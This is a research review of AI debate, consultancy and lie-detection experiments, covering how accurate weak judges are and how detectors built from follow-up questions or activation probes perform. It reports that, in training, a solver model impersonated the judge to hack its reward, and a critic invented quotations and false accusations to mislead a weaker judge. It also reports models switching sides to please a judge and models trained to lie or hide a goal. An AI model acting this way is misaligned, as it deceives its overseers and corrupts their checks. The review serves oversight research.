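The same paper reports mixed results for AI judges. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance (p = 0.068), and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers then instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a mistaken general view, as many people do. Its accuracy was 13% before the debates and 8% after them. Consultancy raised the accuracy of these mistaken judges from 11% to 21%, but judges who started with the correct view fell from 92% to 75%, so Claude seems to have deferred to whichever consultant it was given.

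The table gives results from experiments in which researchers assigned the answers. The starting figures for Khan and colleagues come from judges who had no expert help.

| Experts and judges | Accuracy beforehand | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | about 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 experts, human judges | about 50% | 78% | 80% |
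| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, human judges | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, AI judges | 48% | 76% | 54% |
| Rahman and colleagues: AI experts, human judges | 61–63% | 70% | 60% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*: AI experts, human judges | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

### Critics who are free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a weaker AI model's verdicts would be accurate enough to use as rewards when training a stronger one. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree, and the weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend an answer it rejected. The proposer presumably believed its solution was correct, so a wrong answer was usually an honest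 mistake, and the experiment measures how well debate exposes errors when the debaters are sincere.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer had no critic, for five pairs of models. They scored the judges by macro-F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. One of the three gains shrank from 14 points to 7 when they gave the judge simpler instructions.

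Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In one of the critic–judge pairs where debate did not help, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts it gave without a critic. This fell to 16–31% with a critic present, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's statements as if they were testimony. With only five pairs, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of these two conditions from those of the models' general ability.

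### What helped the judge

Some of debate's advantage may come simply from hearing two speakers. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges rejected 60% of dishonest experts and, if half the experts were honest, accepted about 88% of honest ones. That is a d-prime of about 1.4. A judge with the same ability who hears one expert of each kind and picks the more convincing should be right

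Φ(1.4 / √2) ≈ 84%

of the time, which is exactly what the judges achieved in debates. The same calculation predicts at least 86% for Khan and colleagues' human judges, who reached 88%. So the two speakers might not have needed to answer each other at all.

This is only a rough argument. It assumes that the judge's impressions of the two experts are independent, although both draw on the same story. It also fails for the GPT-4 experts, predicting 89% accuracy when the judges reached 78%. Perhaps judges learned more by questioning a single GPT-4 consultant at length than by watching two copies argue. Researchers could settle the matter by comparing debate with a set-up in which two experts argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments.

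*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a related test on programming problems. Adding a second, independent consultant did not bring the judge's performance up to the level reached with debate. Each consultant defended its own solution and neither argued against the other's, so the judge had nobody looking for faults.

#### Quotations

Checkable quotations matter a great deal when the judge cannot see the evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more text per round than the two debaters together, yet judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate, so the amount quoted does not explain debate's advantage. An opponent helps by choosing passages that the other side would rather leave out, and most of the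 consultancies in which the judge chose the wrong answer involved such omissions.

The experiment on unfamiliar science topics suggests that debates can also help without verified quotations. The 324 people who read a debate improved by about ten points. They had to decide which of two accounts was more plausible, and an account that had to explain away Concorde may simply have seemed less likely.

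#### Rebuttals and questions

Most of the benefit seems to come from the opponent's first criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing all later speeches made no measurable difference to accuracy, and judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask the debaters questions. This is surprising because asking questions is supposed to be a judge's best way of exposing evasion. An opponent who already knows the story may ask better questions than a judge who does not.

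Rebuttals may help weaker judges more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions before an AI judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic did not help their standard judge. But when they stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the reply made its verdicts more reliable, because the judge went back to examining the mathematics.

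#### Signs of bad faith

Judges respond to signs of dishonesty, as their treatment of exposed lies shows, but they also respond to style. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had relied on superficial behaviour in 13% of the wrongly judged debates they examined. Some signs of dishonesty are obvious. When Kenton and colleagues told one model to give wrong answers, it sometimes wrote things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see them. These slips disappeared after training because the model ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly.

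None of this shows how much of debate's benefit comes from detecting insincerity. A judge who reads that the inspection found corroded bearings can reject Holt's case without wondering what Holt believes. Experimenters could separate detecting insincerity from weighing evidence by also asking judges which debater believed its answer, and by including debates in which a debater believes the wrong answer. If judges rejected sincere and insincere debaters equally often when both were wrong, they would be responding to the evidence alone.

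### Training debaters to win

Making debaters more persuasive could help the wrong side as much as the right one. Khan and colleagues tested this by varying how many versions of an argument a model wrote before another model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters and gave them Elo ratings like those of chess players. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

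1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Each debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If a debater's rating is 100 points higher when it has the right answer, that answer should win 64% of the time when the debater argues against a copy of itself. Debaters generally did better with the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. Judges therefore became more accurate as the debaters improved.

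In consultancies, the same process helped the wrong side more, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest were already good at defending true answers and had more room to improve at defending false ones. But this was also true of the models in debates, so the lack of an opponent in consultancies seems to explain the different result.

Picking the best of several arguments only approximates training a model to argue. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about QuALITY stories, with each debater defending the wrong answer half the time, and found that judges became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues describe less encouraging results for critics in 2026. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that making the critic more persuasive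 added little. Wells, Velja and colleagues trained a solver and a critic on mathematics. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on this point. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

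Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. By 60% of the way through training, it did so almost every time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver trained with an answer key reached 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points, so it helped mainly by keeping the judge reliable.

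The critic did not become more honest. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. The standard judge seldom gave these quibbles a majority of its votes. Against the judge that could not reason at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and that judge often believed it.

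The critic's reward explains why its concessions became uninformative. At first, an objection might have suggested that the critic had found a fault, and agreement that it had not. When a critic objects to everything, the judge has only the quality of its objections to go on. When the researchers did not limit the length of the objections, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured longer speeches. They had to restrict critics to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

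Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent, or too unlikely to change its verdict, for the critic to learn which honest arguments worked.

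## AI debaters arguing against their own measured beliefs

To study insincerity separately from error, Carro and colleagues had AI models debate questions with no agreed answer. They collected 250 scenarios, mostly moral dilemmas, and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one dilemma, a scientist realises the military will probably use her work for mass destruction and must decide whether to continue.

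Before any debate, the researchers measured the beliefs of four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times, required a clear answer of at most 50 words, and took the most common answer as the model's belief. Then they reworded the questions and asked again. The models rarely changed their answers when the wording stayed the same, but rewording made a large difference. The researchers dropped every question on which any model gave inconsistent answers to different wordings, which left 145 questions.

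In the main set of debates, the two models each wrote three speeches of about 200 words, and both wrote at the same time. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, so every model argued both for and against its measured belief. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then decided which position was right. In a second set, the debaters took turns, and Haiku tended to favour whoever spoke second. Haiku also judged consultancies.

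Before the turn-taking debates and the consultancies, the researchers let each model choose its side. They first described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's belief. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. Models often switched to the side this judge seemed likely to favor, but they rarely switched when the researchers left out the description. Models will therefore argue insincerely, even when no one assigns them a position, if doing so seems likely to help them win.

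### More persuasive for, better written against

All four models had higher Elo ratings and won more consultancies when they argued for what they believed. The size of the advantage varied. In the turn-taking debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but it fell well behind when both argued against them.

The researchers then showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it. They did not tell GPT-5-chat which was which. It more often chose the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

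It also found these arguments more aggressive towards the opponent, but an appendix shows the difference was small. When asked which argument attacked less, GPT-5-chat chose the one against the debater's belief in 46.4% of pairs. A judge who always picked the more aggressive argument as the insincere one would therefore be right 53.6% of the time. That corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.13, roughly half what people achieve when judging whether strangers are lying.

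The two results are compatible because Haiku read a whole debate and decided which position was right, while GPT-5-chat compared single speeches for particular qualities. A debater who has to defend taking a bribe may offer more examples and attack harder because the position is difficult to defend, and still lose. Carro and colleagues suggest another reason, that lying takes mental effort and leads people to give more elaborate accounts, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

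### A judge who may have agreed already

The persuasive advantage could also come from the judge's own opinions. Many of the 145 questions have an answer that most people would accept. One asks whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications she does not have, and another whether a judge should take a bribe. Carro and colleagues could sort the questions by the moral principle the models put first, which suggests the four models largely agreed. If Haiku, the judge, agreed too, a debater arguing against its own belief was usually also arguing against Haiku's.

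Haiku's verdicts fit this explanation. It judged each question many times, with different debaters on each side, and chose the same position in 78% of consultancies, 84% of simultaneous debates and 86% of turn-taking debates. Coin tosses would average only about 58% to 64%, depending on the number of repeats. If only the debaters' skill had mattered, swapping sides would have split the verdicts about evenly. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part, but they did not measure those beliefs.

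Suppose all four models believe the same answer to a question, and Haiku favours that answer 84% of the time no matter which model defends it. Debaters arguing for their beliefs will then win 84% of the debates, even if belief has no effect on how well they argue. The appendices give each model separate ratings for arguing with and against its beliefs, but these do not rule out this explanation.

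A fairer test would compare believers and non-believers who defend the same position. If o3 thought the scientist should stop and GPT-4o thought she should continue, both could argue before the same judge that she should stop. If o3 did better than its general skill would predict across many such questions, belief would probably be helping.

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that AI judges favour positions they agree with. They asked models to rate how persuasive arguments from a collection of 27,756 were. A bare assertion that matched the judge's trained beliefs scored higher than a well-made argument against them, even when the judge was told to assess only the rhetoric. The same bias appeared when models judged debates. This makes GPT-5-chat's preferences more surprising. If it shared the debaters' beliefs, it should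 have marked down their arguments against those beliefs, but it rated those arguments clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues never asked a judge which debater was insincere, and no human took part. A judge who named the loser as the insincere debater might often have been right, but only by knowing AI models' usual beliefs. Gamba and colleagues' student debates had the same weakness.

The rules also forbade debaters to concede, which prevented one of the suspected traces from appearing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, much of the same team made debaters follow a consistent line of reasoning, fearing that models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and merely word it differently. Drift towards the other side's view might reveal what a debater believes, so this rule may have suppressed another useful trace.

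Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with a judge who must say which debater is arguing against its belief.

### What counts as a model's belief

Consistent answers are a sensible minimum requirement for belief, because a model whose answers change when the question is reworded has no settled view to argue against. But a consistent answer may be only a habit. A model trained to disapprove of bribery will express disapproval every time, whether or not this affects anything else it does. Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak.

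Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how well models hold on to plain facts, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Without giving any evidence against these facts, they told a model that friends should trust each other, or persuaded it to admit that its knowledge was only statistical and then asked how it could be sure of anything. Across two groups of eight models, they found conversations in which models abandoned a fact or declined to take a view. Some newer models held out longer.

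Sokol and colleagues were looking for conversations that would undermine a model's grasp of arithmetic, so their results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. But if a conversation can do that, giving three speeches against its own view of a moral dilemma might also change a model's view. Carro and colleagues measured the models' beliefs only before the debates, so they could not tell whether the models had moved towards the side they defended, as human debaters do.

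A stricter test is whether a model uses the belief when nobody asks about it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained some models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's sex. They then asked for a translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where its verb and adjective have different forms for men and women. The model used the feminine forms, although it denied knowing the user's sex when asked directly. Across many such indirect tasks, their best pair of models, one trained to assume a woman and the other a man, acted on the trained belief 78% of the time on average.

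Models that other researchers had trained to lie did less well. One that was supposed to believe the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Some may only have learned to produce a false sentence in response to a certain question. Researchers could check Carro and colleagues' debaters in a similar way, by giving them a practical task in which the dilemma comes up in passing and observing what they do.

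Playing a role makes a model's beliefs even harder to establish. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, point out that a model playing a company's spokesman may hold different beliefs while it is in the role. A debater assigned a position is in a similar situation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still have too few examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. "Measured prior belief" is therefore the safer term, because it refers only to the answer a model gave consistently before it had to argue.

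### Finding the wolf from what it says

Some of the closest recent work on judging AI speakers from a transcript uses party games such as Werewolf, in which wolves pretend to be villagers. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 150 games that 12 AI models had played in Chinese. They gave five AI judges 480 separate remarks, half by ordinary wolves and half by ordinary villagers, along with a few labelled examples from other games.

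The judges identified the speaker's side correctly between 61% and 70% of the time. If they were equally good at recognising wolves and villagers, their d-prime was about 0.5 to 1.1, well above what people achieve with strangers. However, they saw only one remark at a time, so they could not look for contradictions between remarks or compare an answer with the question before it.

Wolves also know who their teammates are and want different people voted out, so they may talk differently even when they tell the truth. Cui and colleagues therefore say they measured the language of a role and did not establish which remarks were lies. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), in which GPT-4-Turbo had to name the two mafia players from a game transcript, treats everything those players said as a lie.

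Several differences in language remained after Cui and colleagues controlled for the length of the remarks and the model that wrote them. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing doubt. They used fewer aggressive words, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters attacked slightly more when they argued against their beliefs. Aggression is therefore unlikely to be a general sign of insincerity. Human raters scored wolves 0.42 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 3, for their tendency to defend themselves with needlessly long explanations. A judge might recognise this in an ordinary dispute too, but a sincere speaker who is falsely accused may also explain too much.

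Word counts can mislead. Almost all of the wolves' apparent extra emotional language came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"). One wolf used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which describes the evidence and reveals little about the speaker's feelings.

In a further experiment, six models each wrote a remark for the same point in the same game, first as a villager and then as a wolf told to speak like a villager. They used more words expressing certainty as wolves. The preceding conversation was identical, so it can't explain the difference, but the researchers changed both the model's identity and its instructions, and either could explain it. Debate researchers could borrow the design by giving two models with opposite beliefs the same side to argue at the same point in a debate.

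### Follow-up questions

A questioner can reset an AI speaker after each answer, much as Barnes and colleagues proposed questioning saved copies of a debater. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) used this to build a lie detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. After a suspected lie, they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it, and a simple statistical program learned which patterns of answers tend to follow lies.

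Some of the questions were nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. A clever liar can prepare for questions about lying or about facts, but would struggle to know how an innocent speaker would answer nonsense. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 never admitted that it had just lied.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their detector only on lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction. It scored above 0.99 on new topics, and on two other models it scored 0.88 (Alpaca) and 0.80 (Vicuna).

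It did worse on new kinds of lie. The score fell to 0.76 when a model lied to achieve a goal, for example as a pet seller hiding a breed's health problems. When a model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user, the score was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Using the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", instead of the answers alone, raised the score to 0.74.

Later tests showed the same weakness. Cooney and colleagues found that, on newer models, the method worked much better on lies the models were instructed to tell than on lies they had learned in training. Hopkins and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied. The models became good at this for the kinds of lie they were trained on, but much less so for other kinds.

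| Detector | AUC on lies like those in training | AUC on other kinds of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiardi and colleagues: unrelated questions | above 0.99 | 0.76 (to achieve a goal), 0.42 (to agree with the user) |
| Cooney and colleagues: unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 (built in by training) |
| Hopkins and colleagues: "Did you lie?" after training | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |

Hopkins and colleagues think their detectors learned the surface features of each situation. A detector trained on models that falsely denied one ability could recognise models that hid their skill at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Some of the labels may also have been wrong. When GPT-5 checked them, about a quarter changed, often because a model had altered its answer at random rather than to please the user.

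Models detected lies better when they read the transcript as an outsider than when asked whether they themselves had lied. With simple prompts and no extra training, a large model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. This is encouraging for judges who have only a transcript, but many of the lies contradicted facts that a large model would know, such as whether a television personality had gone to prison. A reader can do well on these by spotting the false claim and assuming the speaker knew better. That would not work for a moral dilemma, where neither answer is known to be false.

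Follow-up questions have not yet been shown to work on debaters. Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector sometimes flagged a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so, which suggests that it partly detects readiness to lie. Sincere and insincere debaters receive the same instructions to win, so this signal might not distinguish them. A simpler check is to ask a fresh copy of each debater the disputed question without giving it a position to defend, as Carro and colleagues did. The judge then relies on evidence from outside the dispute, and the check fails if the copy also hides its belief.

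Other detectors, called probes, read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. The transcripts had the same structure, so a judge could not have told them apart from the text, but a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Probes are not always this reliable. Cooney and colleagues found that theirs did much worse on lies built in by training, and *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that adding a question about truthfulness before reading the activations helped with some Llama tests but made results worse for Qwen models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also designed their probes to detect statements that a model believes are false,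 so such a probe would have nothing to detect in a debater that, like Holt, used only statements it believed.
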